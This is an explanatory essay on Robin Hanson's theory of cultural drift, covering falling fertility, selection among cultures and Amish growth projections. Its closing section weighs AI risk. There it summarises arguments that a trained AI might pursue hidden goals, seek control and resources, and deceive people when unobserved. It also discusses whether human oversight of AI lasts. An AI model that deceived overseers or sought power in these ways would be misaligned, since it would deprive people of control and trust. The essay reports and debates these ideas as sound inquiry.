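# Robin Hanson on cultural drift and the values of AI

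## What Hanson means by cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson uses the term "cultural drift" for change in a society's shared norms and values that selection no longer keeps adaptive, meaning within the range that lets the society persist and grow. He thinks the rich modern world has drifted in this way for a century or more. On his university biography page, *Robin D. Hanson*, he names cultural drift as the underlying cause of the worldwide fall in fertility. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* (July 2024), he noted that AIs made in the human image would take their key norms from human culture, and perhaps its drift too.

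Hanson works at George Mason University and pioneered prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. Before that, he spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. He wrote *The Age of Em* (2016), about a society of human brains emulated on computers, and co-wrote *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), about hidden motives, with Kevin Simler.

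### Why copying pays, and when it does harm

People learn most of what they do from other people, and each generation changes a little of what it learned. This produces a pattern of "descent with modification", as Lewens (2024) puts it in *Cultural Selection*, that resembles Darwinian evolution. Researchers call the process cultural evolution. Practices and beliefs vary, and people copy some versions more than others. Cultural evolution is much faster than genetic evolution. In an interview, Ivan's *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson says this is because a person inherits genes from two parents but habits from any number of people, many of them the same age.

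Copying usually helps even when the copier doesn't know why a practice works. Learning for oneself is hard and sometimes impossible, and a tradition can hold more knowledge than anyone could gather in a lifetime. In *History as evolution*, Nunn (2021) adds that the environment has to stay fairly stable. A model in a lecture by Nunn (2022) compares traditionalists, who repeat the previous generation's actions, with people who ignore the past and learn the true state of the world, which reduces their payoff by κ. If a wrong action reduces the payoff by L, and tradition is out of date with probability p, traditionalists lose pL on average while learners always lose κ. Copying is therefore better as long as pL is smaller than κ. When the world changes slowly, p is small, but faster change raises p and can make copying the worse choice.

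Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, whose mathematical models helped to found the field, stressed another drawback of copying. People who copy without knowing the reasons will also copy things that hurt them. Hanson's *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (May 2024) gives an example about fishing. If people can see who catches the most fish for the least effort, and can tell which of that person's habits have to do with fishing, they copy those habits and do well. Often nobody can tell, so people use a cruder rule and copy nearly everything about whoever seems successful overall, including their nets, prayers and opinions about marriage. The result then depends on what counts as success, and if a society admires the wrong people, the rule spreads the wrong habits.

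### Selection within a culture and selection among cultures

Hanson's argument depends on who is free to try something different. A musician acting alone can write an odd song, and a single shop can try a new way of keeping stock. If it works, the neighbours copy it. This is selection within a culture, and Hanson does not object to it. He thinks technology and business practice now improve at record rates.

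Norms and status markers (the signs by which people decide whom to admire) are hard to improve within a culture. People penalize anyone who departs from a norm, even when the alternative is better, so a better norm is unlikely to succeed in one household and spread from there. Hanson writes that improving this kind of behaviour "requires selection of cultures, not just selection within cultures." Whole cultures have to differ in their norms, and those with better norms have to grow or be imitated while the others decline or die. This process requires enough cultures, sufficiently insulated from each other, with new ones appearing as old ones disappear.

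Hanson takes his analogy from biology. Members of a species must share certain features to produce offspring together. These features cannot vary much within the species, so they evolve mainly because some species survive and branch while others die out. Hanson also claims that this selection among species matters more than selection within them. As support, he says in the interview with Ivan that more of today's life descends from fragmented habitats such as coral reefs, rainforests and rivers, where species are small and numerous, and that industries with many small firms innovate more than industries with a few big ones. Asked how large the biological effect is, he called it substantial and said he would have to go back to the papers. His claim that selection among species matters more is therefore less secure than the point that individual experiment cannot improve a feature everybody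 must share.

Ivan also pointed out that the analogy is weak in one respect, because cultures lack the fairly sharp boundaries that species have. A finance department may have more in common with finance departments at other companies than with the engineers in its own. Hanson accepted this and restated his view in terms of how large a group has to change together for a given behaviour to change. The group could be a family, a company, a nation, or nearly the whole world. He worries about behaviours that only the largest groups can change. His example is payment for organs, which he says only Iran allows.

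A programming tool is at the harmless end of that range. A programmer who likes a new debugger can install it this afternoon and know by next week whether it saves time. Colleagues can watch, copy or ignore it. But if the employer insists that everyone use one programming language, the choice applies to the whole firm and has to be tested by how well the firm does.

A company's internal culture consists largely of such choices. Hanson gives the example of a company rule about how to write documentation. No employee can opt out of it, and it is tested only through the company's success against rivals. Managers have the money and authority to repair a bad culture, but they mostly fail. Hanson discusses this with Jim Rutt, who has run corporate turnarounds, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*. Rutt guessed that about a third of turnarounds succeed. In one of his, he replaced 100 of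 110 employees and could still detect traces of the old habits three years later. Hanson thinks industry as a whole avoids the problem because bad firms go under and better ones replace them. The evidence is partly anecdotal, but it suggests that deliberate repair is hard even where one person can dismiss almost everybody.

No law stops a couple from breaking the norm about when to marry by marrying at twenty. But most people their age plan to wait, universities and employers arrange the early years of a career on the assumption that they will, and friends may wonder what the hurry is. Breaking the norm doesn't give the couple a society in which marrying at twenty is easy and respected. The results of marrying early also take decades to show, and by then so much else has happened that neighbours can learn little from them. Hanson's distinction therefore holds here, though as a matter of degree.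 Some norms are impossible to vary alone, but many more are just difficult to vary, and a small group that keeps to itself can make it easier.

Hanson mainly fears cases where four conditions hold together: people cannot link the behaviour to an observable outcome, conformity prevents small trials, norms change fast, and something other than reason drives the change. Weak selection among cultures would not cause trouble by itself, because stable norms that selection had already tested would keep working as long as conditions suited them. I expect a defender of modern values to dispute the condition about reason, since fast change is nothing to fear if people change their norms for good reasons.

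Hanson answers that, on his reading of cultural evolution research, copying came first and reasoning came later, as one of the useful "gadgets" that culture produced. Culture would then have led people to reason only about choices they can judge well that way, and the worth of a shared norm is among the hardest things to judge. This account of how reasoning began is plausible, but it does not show that any particular modern change of values lacked good reasons.

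### What "adaptive" means

Hanson calls a norm adaptive if it helps a group and its way of life persist and grow, and maladaptive if it hinders them. He pictures each culture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Cultures within an adaptive region of this space grow and split into daughter cultures, while those outside it shrink and disappear. Life inside the region is not necessarily pleasant or just.

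A norm can grow more popular for years and still ruin the group that holds it. Hanson imagines all Harry Potter fans deciding to be celibate. The fandom might keep recruiting for a long time, but its members would leave no children to carry on anything else they cared about.

Having many descendants comes closer to what Hanson means, and he moves fairly freely between "culture" and "lineage". But one can survive without the other. If most of the children in a sect's large families leave it, the founders' descendants multiply while the sect dies. A monastic order, whose members have no children, can last for centuries by recruiting.

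Hanson does not use "adaptive" to mean good. He expects small, fertile religious groups such as the Amish to outgrow the present culture, and he tells Ivan that these groups do not value open intellectual inquiry, which is what he values most in the present culture. He would be sorry to see them win, even though they are better adapted by his own measure.

Hanson's *Our Big Oops* (February 2025) argues that even people who do not value adaptiveness for its own sake should worry about losing it, because "maladaptive lineages go away". Anyone who wants to achieve something through descendants in the far future needs to have descendants then. As a claim about means, this is hard to dispute, and it covers many ends, since art, science, justice and faith all need people to carry them on. But it applies only to people with such long-range aims. It also leaves open whether converts could carry on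 those aims in place of descendants, and how much a culture should give up to survive. If a culture lasted by giving up everything its members had valued, its survival would not serve their aims.

Hanson also has a reason for alarm that does not depend on plans for the distant future. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes a passage from his post "Betrayed By Culture" in which he says he has lost trust in something he had "implicitly and deeply loved and trusted". If the best reason to trust inherited values is that selection tested them, that reason does not apply to values that arose after the testing stopped. People who hold their values for other reasons, such as finding the arguments for them convincing, will feel less betrayed.

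### Random drift and drift with a direction

Biologists use "genetic drift" to mean changes in gene frequencies that come from chance, with no bias towards any outcome. Part of what Hanson describes is a similar process in which norms change, and the changes do harm even when they favour no direction.

A simple model shows why. A culture is a point x in a space of n dimensions, with the adaptive peak at zero. Its fitness, meaning its capacity to persist and grow, falls with the square of its distance from the peak: W = W₀ − s|x|². The culture starts at the peak, and in each generation every coordinate takes a random step with mean zero and variance σ². After t generations the average position is still the peak, but the average squared distance from it is nσ²t, so average fitness has dropped by snσ²t. Steps in opposite directions cancel out in the average position but not in average fitness,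 because moving away from the peak in any direction lowers fitness. Without selection, this loss keeps accumulating. When there are many cultures and selection is strong, those that stray furthest shrink and those near the peak replace them.

The model assumes that a culture starts at the peak. If a culture is already well down the slope, perhaps because new technology has moved the peak, a small random step is about as likely to help as to harm. Hanson has to assume that the cultures of a few centuries ago fitted their circumstances well, and he also holds that circumstances have changed very fast since. If both are true, some departures from old norms must have been improvements, but the model doesn't show which ones.

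His "drift" covers more than random change, though. In the Rutt interview he treats it as what remains after setting aside two other kinds of change. The first follows a programme that selection favoured long ago, as when people behave differently in winter. The second happens because some cultures outcompete others. Defining drift as the remainder is risky, because an observer who sees no function in a new norm may have missed it. For example, people who relax a rule of chastity after reliable contraception arrives may be adjusting sensibly to new conditions, an explanation of a kind Hanson discusses with Rutt.

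Hanson thinks some of the leftover change also has a direction, with societies sliding back towards the forager habits that selection had once moved farmers away from. *Culture Drift Predicts Decadence* (October 2024) adds a tendency to self-indulgence. He argues that children are selfish until adults train them, and that the head of a company division will pad its budget at the firm's expense unless someone higher up notices. When conditions change quickly, selfish and short-sighted adjustments are the easiest to find, while norms that serve the whole group take longer to rework. He therefore expects more tolerance of laziness, pleasure and short-sightedness, and thinks this is roughly what has happened, since people work less, consume more entertainment, have fewer children and are less willing to die in war.

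This is a weak test, since Hanson knew the trends before he made the prediction. One trend on his list, that people spend more years in education, even seems to contradict the prediction because it looks like patience. He has to add that the extra schooling is a poor investment.

A reader commenting under Hanson's essay doubted that "drift" was the right word for something so directional, and proposed selection at a lower level instead. For example, a division head who grabs budget may well be promoted, and other managers learn from this. Selection within the firm then rewards conduct that damages the firm. This account fits the decadence argument better than drift does, and it suggests different cures: policing from above, enforcement among equals, or harsher competition between groups. It does not refute Hanson, because such indulgence can continue only if selection among the larger units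 has become too weak to stop it. Part of the disagreement is also about vocabulary, since in the mathematics of random processes "drift" means the steady, directional part of a process, which is almost the opposite of its meaning in genetics.

### How the idea got its name

Hanson has tried several names for the idea. The dated list in his *My Culture Posts* begins with "On Value Drift" in February 2018. It has no entries between August 2018 and "What If Culture Is Unstable?" in October 2023, but many after that. The first title on it to contain "cultural drift" is "Beware Cultural Drift", his essay of 11 April 2024 in the magazine *Quillette*. He posted "Hail Richerson & Boyd" the same day. He discussed the *Quillette* essay with Rutt in an episode that Metacast's *EP 235 Robin Hanson on Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) dates to 17 April, and said he had only realised in the past few months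 that low fertility was a symptom of something deeper.

A month after the *Quillette* essay, in "I Fear Maladaptive Culture", Hanson suggested that "maladaptive culture" might be the better name, but the old one stuck. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* reports that he gave a talk on cultural drift at that year's Manifest conference and said he was "scared, because this is a really big fundamental problem". "Our Big Oops", of 22 February 2025, summarizes his whole case. He has since told Ivan that the term is tentative and that he is looking for a framing that more people would engage with. He was still writing about the subject in October 2026, when he published a post called "Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift".

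## The argument that selection among cultures has weakened

Hanson gives his fullest account of the argument in the interview with Ivan, where he compares the present with the year 1700. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The world has far fewer distinct cultures than it had.
2. The cultures that remain rarely die.
3. Their norms change faster, because activists and status contests push them.
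4. The circumstances that norms have to fit also change faster.
5. Shared norms therefore move away from what is adaptive.

### Premise 1: variety has collapsed

In 1700 most people lived in largely self-sufficient peasant communities of about a thousand. Empires took taxes and conscripts from them but cared little how they lived, so Hanson counts hundreds of thousands of separate cultures. Nation-building then merged these into one or two hundred. Governments imposed a common language and common measures, often against local wishes, as France did in the late 1800s. Over the last century, Hanson says, the world's elites have in turn merged into a monoculture.

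His evidence for the last step is mostly his personal impression that the ambitious young people he meets, whatever country they come from, present themselves as ready to fit into any international organization. When Ivan asked for numbers, Hanson said the hard part was deciding how much weight to give each dimension of culture. He gives little weight to food, clothing or entertainment, since fans of *Star Trek* and fans of *Star Wars* live in much the same way. He would accept a count of ten surviving cultures, because ten is still tiny compared with hundreds of thousands.

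The starting figure is probably too high as well. Villages across Catholic Europe belonged to a church with firm rules about marriage, so they were not independent trials of the norms that matter most to Hanson. He allows that Christianity may be an exception. The number of living languages suggests that more variety survives than he thinks. *Research Call Friday 27th March* (2026), a forum discussion of cultural evolution, puts it at about 7,100, with over 40% under threat. But language is a rough measure of culture, since peoples who speak different languages may hold the same views about careers and children.

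One reader of Hanson's essay "Our Big Oops" replied that the monoculture is already breaking up, as America retreats from internationalism, China rises and the internet divides. Another argued that elites were similarly uniform in the late 19th century and then split. Hanson answered that such trends fluctuate, but that the movement towards integration over centuries is "pretty unmistakable". The second reader still doubted this, citing Catholic Europe, where a fairly uniform outlook lasted only until printing and Protestantism broke it up. Hanson may be right about the direction, but if elites split again within a century or two, variety would return on about the same timescale as the decline he expects.

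Convergence may also be a sign that adaptation is working. In *Cultural Evolution*, a theory of how cultures come to differ, Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026) argue that societies grow more alike as they adapt to a common environment, although some diversity persists. Hanson would still have reason to worry, because similar societies have few alternatives to fall back on when conditions change.

### Premise 2: cultures rarely die

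Peasants lived close to starvation and often suffered wars and epidemics. A village that adopted a harmful marriage custom weakened, and its neighbours absorbed it. Rich and peaceful societies can survive such mistakes for a long time. Hanson's last clear example of a large culture suffering for losing a war is Austria's after the First World War. The main remaining selection pressure is differential fertility (groups with more children grow faster), which takes centuries to have much effect.

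But a norm can disappear without anyone dying. On the podcast Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen suggested to Joseph Henrich, a Harvard researcher on cultural evolution, that ideas can spread without groups dying out, and Henrich agreed. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* gives the example of governments everywhere, which by 1870 had seen that Britain was winning and were copying it. This is partly why men around the world wear suits and play football.

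Copying of this kind works best when the advantage is huge. In Slate Star Codex's *Cultural Evolution 2*, Scott Alexander argues that countries copied industrial societies because these were so far ahead, which does not mean that slightly better ideas will spread or slightly harmful ones die out. The norms that worry Hanson have slow effects that are hard to trace, so copying is least reliable at correcting them.

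Hanson also thinks that copying can make things worse. *My Fertility Posts* summarizes his November 2023 argument that having fewer children can raise a person's status, and that other people then copy whatever high-status people do. This is a good reply, but it changes the premise. Selection among norms would then be strong but favour the wrong ones. Only selection through the growth and death of whole populations would have weakened.

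### Premise 3: norms change faster

By Hanson's account, peasants tried to live as their parents had, and norms changed too slowly for any one generation to notice. Around 1900, artists and intellectuals known as modernists began to seek cultural change for its own sake. High schools and colleges then brought together teenagers who would once have gone to work among adults, and their youth movements became one of the main ways culture changed. Hanson says that in his surveys about conflicts between young and old, the young win at least three-quarters of the time. That figure may be too high, since people remember successful youth movements better than failed ones.

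Rapid change isn't harmful in itself, and young people are often the first to meet new conditions. Hanson grants that youth movements would be useful if they responded to the ways their society was failing to adapt. He thinks they respond to other things, so the changes they bring are close to random in whether they help a society adapt. He offers no measurements to support this premise, and it badly needs them. Campaigns for vaccination and clean water also changed norms, and they plainly helped societies persist.

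### Premise 4: circumstances change faster

The world economy once took about a thousand years to double. Hanson tells Ivan that it now takes less than twenty, which is fifty times faster, but elsewhere he gives a figure of 24 years for the period since 1980, which is closer to forty times faster. Within a few generations people moved from the countryside to cities and from factories to offices, and they spent many more years in school. But economic output is only a rough guide to how far norms need to move. Ivan suggests weighting changes by their effect on selection, with birth control probably at the top.

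This premise has become more important in Hanson's recent work. In *The End of Culture* (2026), he attributes the drift of the last few centuries mainly to capitalism, which changed the areas of life under its control so fast that the rest could not keep up. In this account norms mostly lag behind events, whereas in the third premise they wander. Norms should change more if they lag and less if they wander. Galor and colleagues also start from a mismatch between inherited traits and new conditions, but in their theory the mismatch sets off adaptation, as parents pass on what works, societies borrow from each other and better-suited groups grow, so Hanson has to show that this process is now too slow.

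### From the premises to the conclusion

Hanson does not use the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, but it makes the logic exact:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z measures how well a culture's norms fit its circumstances, and w is its growth factor, its size in the next period divided by its size now. A bar marks an average over all cultures, and Δ marks a change. The covariance measures selection among cultures, and is positive when better-fitting cultures grow faster. The last term measures change inside each culture.

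Suppose two cultures are the same size. The first has a trait value of 0.8 and a growth factor of 1.2, and the second has a trait value of 0.3 and a growth factor of 0.8. Within each culture, the trait value falls by 0.03.

- The average trait is 0.55 and the average growth factor is 1.
- Cov(w, z) = (1.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3)/2 − 1 × 0.55 = 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05.
- E(w Δz) = (1.2 × −0.03 + 0.8 × −0.03)/2 = −0.03.
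- The average trait therefore rises by 0.02, to 0.57.

Both cultures got worse, but the average improved because the better one grew. If there is only one culture, the covariance is zero and the average falls by 0.03.

The first premise is that cultures now differ less in z, and the second is that they differ less in w. Either change shrinks the covariance. With growth factors of 1.1 and 0.9, for example, selection adds only 0.025 and the average falls by 0.005. The changes described in the third and fourth premises increase the internal slippage, since a culture's fit can worsen when either its norms or its circumstances change.

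The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds whatever the numbers are and cannot show that internal change is negative. If people arrive at better norms by reasoning or copying, Δz is positive and even a single world culture improves. Hanson says in *A Governance Innovation Crisis* that variety, selection pressures and rates of change are now "far from adequate", but he does not say what levels would be adequate. The comparison with 1700 suggests which way each has moved. His main evidence that they are now inadequate is falling birth rates.

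### Falling fertility as evidence

When Hanson looked for the causes of low birth rates, he found about half a dozen cultural trends that all pushed birth rates down. In Orchid's interview series *Conceivable with Noor*, he mentions long career paths that are hard to rejoin after a break, and a shift from marrying early and building a life together to marrying once life is settled.

There is little doubt that fertility is declining. Early in 2024 Hanson put the median fertility of the world's nations at 2.0 children per woman, slightly below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population stable, with South Korea and Hong Kong below 0.8. The Niskanen Center reports that on current trends South Korea's population will fall from just under 52 million to below 16 million by 2100. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* cites UN projections that world population will peak around 2080. However, the Council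 on Contemporary Families' *How Do We Know When Fertility Is Too Low?* warns that birth rates below replacement are a poor guide to whether populations will shrink.

Economists have other explanations for the fall in fertility. Claudia Goldin's *Downside of Fertility* traces it mainly to women's greater control over their own lives, which led them to marry later, study longer and have careers. Goldin sees the obstacle as men's inability to promise credibly that they will do their share as fathers. The Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that births fell substantially among American college graduates despite their higher earnings. Hanson could call this a norm about fatherhood that has not kept up with women's work. But Goldin's account suggests that the norm should move further in the modern direction, and it gives no reason to think women's new choices were a mistake.

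*Family Institutions and the Global Fertility Transition* (2025) is more favourable to Hanson. It compares changes within countries over 60 years and finds that larger falls in fertility are only weakly correlated with larger gains in income, education or survival. Marriage and inheritance customs and the spread of norms help explain when and how fast births fell. This evidence suggests that culture matters a great deal, although the lasting influence of local customs is hard to reconcile with a monoculture. *The Puzzle of Falling US Birth Rates since the Great Recession* finds a decline across most demographic groups, concentrated among women under 30, and suggests that the cause may be society-wide or a combination of many factors. That is compatible with Hanson's explanation and with several others.

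French births began to fall in the late 1700s, about a century before the date Hanson gives for the merging of France's peasant cultures into a nation, so the loss of variety did not start the decline there. If norms drifted at random, some of his half-dozen trends should also have raised fertility, but all of them lowered it. Six independent changes would do that only once in 64 times. The coincidence is less striking because he picked the trends for lowering births, but the pattern still looks more like the result of a common cause, such as contraception or paid work for women, than of random drift.

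Even if low fertility is maladaptive, it is only one trend. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* adds mental illness, addiction and loneliness, but only with a "perhaps". In the May 2024 post *How Long Will Population Fall?*, Hanson listed some twenty dimensions of culture, supplied by ChatGPT, on which he expects the world to get worse, including work ethic and respect for age. A cross-cultural researcher objected that neither end of such a scale is better in itself. Hanson replied that by "worse" he meant only less adaptive, and that in each context some direction is better. His list is a prediction drawn from the theory, so it cannot be evidence for the theory.

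### Would innovation halt?

Hanson's forecast of decline depends on a link between population and invention. *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate* (August 2023) argues that growth has been roughly exponential because the easy discoveries are made first, but a richer world can search harder for the rest, and these two effects cancel out. Hanson infers that if the economy shrinks, the rate of innovation will fall by at least the same proportion.

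A reader objected that this means slower innovation, not a halt. Hanson answers that when an economy shrinks exponentially, each year's activity is a shrinking share of all past activity, and that share tends to zero. The economist Chad Jones reaches a similar result with output Y = AᵃN, where A is technology, N is population, and A grows at a rate that depends on both. If N falls exponentially, the growth rate of A does too. Output per person levels off in this model but does not fall, so to get a decline Hanson has to add other problems, such as an older workforce and the loss of economies of scale.

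How much innovation is left? Hanson, in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* (January 2024), compares an economy that doubles every D years with one of the same size that halves every H years. Up to a common factor, the first produces D(2^(T/D) − 1) in T years, and the second produces H over the whole infinite future. Setting these equal gives

T = D log₂(1 + H/D)

Hanson takes D as 23.9 years and supposes that growth turns to decline in 30 years. If the economy then halves every 60 years, T is about 43, so the world can expect 73 years' worth of innovation at past rates. Halving times of 30 and 120 years give 58 and 92 years' worth. He summarizes this as roughly sixty to ninety years' worth, "maybe only a half century". The date of the peak affects the result about as much as any other assumption. If the peak comes in 2080 instead of the mid-2050s, a 60-year halving time gives 99 years'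 worth.

The assumption that innovation follows the size of the economy is based on a long period of growth, and nobody has observed the modern world economy shrinking over several generations. The cultural evolution theorist Robert Boyd thinks that science now depends less on numbers because specialized institutions have made it more efficient. Hanson replies that Boyd probably does not know the relevant economics. But Jones says his own paper's results "are not a forecast". The Center for Global Development's *Ultimate Resource Peaking* also predicts fewer innovators and slower growth in living standards, but says there is "no reason to panic". It seems reasonable to expect a slowdown if population falls and machines do not replace the missing workers, but a halt within a century is much less certain.

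### Would the Amish and Haredim inherit the world?

Some demographers expect selection to end the fertility decline on its own. Collins (2018) models fertility as a partly genetic trait, so people who want large families leave more descendants who also want them. In Hanson's summary, this makes world fertility start to rise around 2060 and reach 2.21 by 2100, instead of 1.82. The main limitation, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition*, is that new circumstances can push fertility down faster than genes push it up. Hanson doubts the rebound because he sees none during the decline of Greece and Rome. This is weak support, since a survey he had linked to, which a reader quoted to him, says recent research suggests that Rome's population was nearly stationary.

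Hanson expects selection to favour whole subcultures that combine large families with isolation, such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews). His model is early Christianity, which he says doubled every 20 years for three centuries. The Amish number about 400,000 and have grown at that pace for over a century. If they doubled 15 more times over the next 300 years, they would number about 13 billion.

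Recent counts change the answer. Isegoria's *The Amish have been breeding themselves for plainness* (2022) quotes Amish populations of 177,910 in 2000 and 373,620 in 2022, which imply a doubling time of 20.6 years. At that rate, the 2022 population would grow to about 9 billion in 300 years. MercatorNet's *One group of Americans has the highest fertility in the world* gives an average doubling time of 19.63 years over the last century, which would produce 15 billion.

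Retention matters much more. Isegoria quotes figures of five or more children per family, with at least 85% joining the church as adults. With five children and 85% retention, each couple leaves 4.25 Amish adults, so the population slightly more than doubles each generation. If retention fell to 60%, each couple would leave three, and with the same generation length the population would be under 100 million after 300 years. At 40%, growth would stop. In *The Insular Fertile Future* (September 2021), Hanson concedes that many of the young leave such groups, which is why he thinks the winners will have to be highly insular as well as fertile.

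Amish population growth threatens that isolation. A reader of Hanson pointed out that the United States could not hold 300 million Amish in small rural communities. Many would have to move to cities, where they would meet the mainstream culture and probably have fewer children. UnHerd estimates that, at the present pace, most Americans would be Amish in two centuries, so the problem would arise well before the end of Hanson's projection.

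These groups also depend on the society around them. One critic called them parasitic, able to exist only under a host's protection. Another reader answered that both groups had lived for a long time, though less comfortably, beside neighbours who were no more advanced than they were. That shows they can survive without modern technology, but they might not keep doubling without modern medicine, and pacifists like the Amish might be unable to defend a continent. The comparison with the Christians is also weakened because Christianity grew partly by converting adults, which the Amish seldom try to do.

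Hanson admits that his projection is naive and claims only that it is more likely than any other specific scenario. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* raises a different objection, that if a fitter culture replaces a less fit one, selection among cultures is working as it should. In terms of the Price equation, the covariance would be small at first but not zero. Hanson replied that people have reason to mind losing what they value in their own culture, and that the fall of such a global culture would cause widespread damage. He also doesn't expect the newcomers to stop cultural drift, because he thinks they would eventually grow rich, trade widely, form their own monoculture and then decline too.

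## Why Hanson sees no special danger in AI value drift

Before Hanson became alarmed by value drift, he accepted it as a normal part of life, and argued from this that people fear AI for the wrong reasons. He set out this view in *On Value Drift* in February 2018. In 2023, when chatbots had made the dangers of AI a popular subject, he defended it in a series of recorded conversations, many with people who disagreed.

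### The argument Hanson opposes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once shared a blog with Hanson, is the best-known defender of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. He expects companies to build systems that plan, invent and persuade far better than people do. He argues that great ability does not bring good values, since a system can pursue almost any goal cleverly. Training rewards behaviour that looks right to the trainers, and a system may learn to produce that behaviour while aiming at something else. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so the system has a reason to take control. If its values leave out what people care about, it will use the world for other ends. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Hanson answers in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, imagines a system that values scientific progress but is neutral about human existence, and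 he would not expect humans to survive it in the long run.

In Yudkowsky's version, one system improves itself so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world before anyone can react, a scenario called "foom". Other versions, such as the one in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), do not rely on a sudden or concentrated takeoff, so refuting foom does not refute the whole argument.

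### Human values would change anyway

Hanson first replies that the future would become strange even without AI. In *On Value Drift* he says that human values have drifted steadily further from where they started, in what looks like a random walk, and he sees no limit to how far they can go. Values drift because people change their minds, whole cultures change together, influence passes by luck from some people to others, and competition favours some values over others. Most of these processes speed up when society changes faster. AI may well make society change faster, but Hanson thinks people who object to that are really objecting to the speed of change.

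In a conversation that the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the AI researcher Katja Grace disputed Hanson's account of history. She suggested that people's instrumental values, the things they want for the sake of something else, change a great deal, while core values such as enjoying life hardly change. Hanson answered that ancient people cared little about happiness compared with people now. He also doubted that anyone can tell which of their aims are fundamental, such as whether they want profit in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to make a profit.

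A small addition to the simple model of random drift shows what they disagree about. Let x be how far one value has moved from its starting point. If each generation adds a random step ε with variance σ² and nothing pulls the value back, the variance of x grows without limit, as σ²t. Now suppose that human nature cancels a fraction k of the distance in each generation:

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − k)xₜ + εₜ

The variance then levels off at σ²/(k(2 − k)). With k = 0.1 it never exceeds about 5.3σ², a level the free random walk passes in the sixth generation. Grace in effect thinks that k is above zero for humans and could be zero for AIs. Hanson thinks it is close to zero for both. He points to the great variety of values that anthropologists have found, and expects genetic engineering and brain emulation to weaken whatever influence biology still has. But all his historical evidence comes from people with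 much the same biology, so it shows how far culture can move values within human nature and is weak evidence about minds that never had that nature.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz told Hanson that an average ancient Greek or Egyptian would, after the first shock, approve of much in the modern world and come to accept the abolition of slavery. Hanson listed things they would hate, such as abandoned gods, neglected family lines and disrespect for elders, and there is no way to test who is right. Mowshowitz also said that he himself would be mostly fine with a civilization that filled the galaxy and held the values of China in 2000 BC. If people today can accept most past human values, but not most of the values an AI might have, then AI does add to the problem of value drift.

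### AIs in the human image

Hanson grants that an AI could in principle have any values. He expects early AIs to have fairly human values because they will take over jobs people used to do. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he adds that companies and their customers roughly choose the values behind an AI's behaviour, test it in unusual situations and pay for most of the mistakes. He told Grace that adults bring up children in a similar way, by pressing them to act as if they shared adult values until they really do.

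The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs trained to fit into the economy will have values like ours. The comparison with children has the same weakness, because a child already has a human brain when schooling begins. Grace also worried that an AI might do all the right things without experiencing anything. Hanson expected customers who cared about this to pay for AIs that have experiences, but Grace thought they might prefer servants without any.

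Commercial pressure also works only on behaviour that somebody notices. A company that sees an AI misbehave in its job will correct that behaviour, but the correction may not change how the AI acts elsewhere. Fitting AIs to human jobs therefore doesn't guarantee that they learn human values.

In the Quillette essay, Hanson grants that AIs might act strangely in unusual situations and might deceive people when they can get away with it. He replies that humans do the same, which is why people test for deception and watch more closely when circumstances change fast. His reply is a reason to trust oversight more than the AIs' values, and oversight may not last. In *On Value Drift*, he says the main danger comes later, when people no longer check AIs often or in detail.

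### Gradual progress and many competitors

Richard Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, reports that Hanson puts the chance of a fast AI takeoff ending the world at less than 1%, mainly because nothing like it has happened before. For that to happen, one small project would have to outgrow the whole world before anyone could respond, and its priorities would have to change radically on the way. Farming and industry brought huge jumps in growth, but they sped up the whole world economy. Companies are already "superintelligent" in that they can do far more than any one person, and they improve themselves, but slowly. A company with 100,000 employees does not grow 100,000 times as fast as a company with one.

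Hanson also doubts that a single discovery could make a system better at everything. He borrows the AI researcher Douglas Lenat's idea that most useful knowledge is specific. Someone running a coal plant needs some general physics, but also has to know the pipes, the staff and their schedules.

If progress is gradual, people can correct their mistakes. Hanson compares an AI to a new housekeeper, who will misunderstand some instructions at first and learn from correction. The employer would be in trouble only if they had to write every instruction in advance and could never change it. A million AIs of similar ability would also keep each other in check.

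His timelines for all this now look too long. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, he said human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. He thought experienced researchers understood how many kinds of task remained, and that recent successes such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo were no more remarkable than those of earlier AI booms. In *AI Risk, Again*, from March 2023, he still expected the next great jump in economic growth only "in the next few centuries". AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Machines still can't do every human job, but a minimum of a century is hard to defend.

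This error weakens Hanson's advice more than his case against foom. In 2019 he compared early work on AI safety to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war, a comparison that makes sense only if the danger is far off. But much as he expected, several companies have advanced at a similar pace through a long series of releases, and so far no single project has left all the others behind.

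### Law instead of shared values

In *Prefer Law to Values* (October 2009), Hanson asks what people would look for in a country to retire to. He suggests they would want low prices, protection from theft and some people they liked, and probably wouldn't consult a survey of the inhabitants' values. He thinks humans will be in a similar position when robots are vastly more capable than they are. If the robots respect property and keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves, humans' savings should buy them a comfortable life, though not a central place in society.

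Hanson thinks self-interest, more than kindness, protects people now. Working adults could band together, kill the retired and take what they own. He argues in the 2023 Quillette essay that they refrain mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval, and because the first such grab would make it easier to target others next. To protect people against a sudden loss of jobs, he suggests insurance that pays out from a worldwide portfolio of the assets AIs need, such as hardware, energy and land. He has noted that most horses could no longer earn their keep when cars replaced them. Humans, unlike horses, can own property, so their future in his scenario depends on whether they can keep it.

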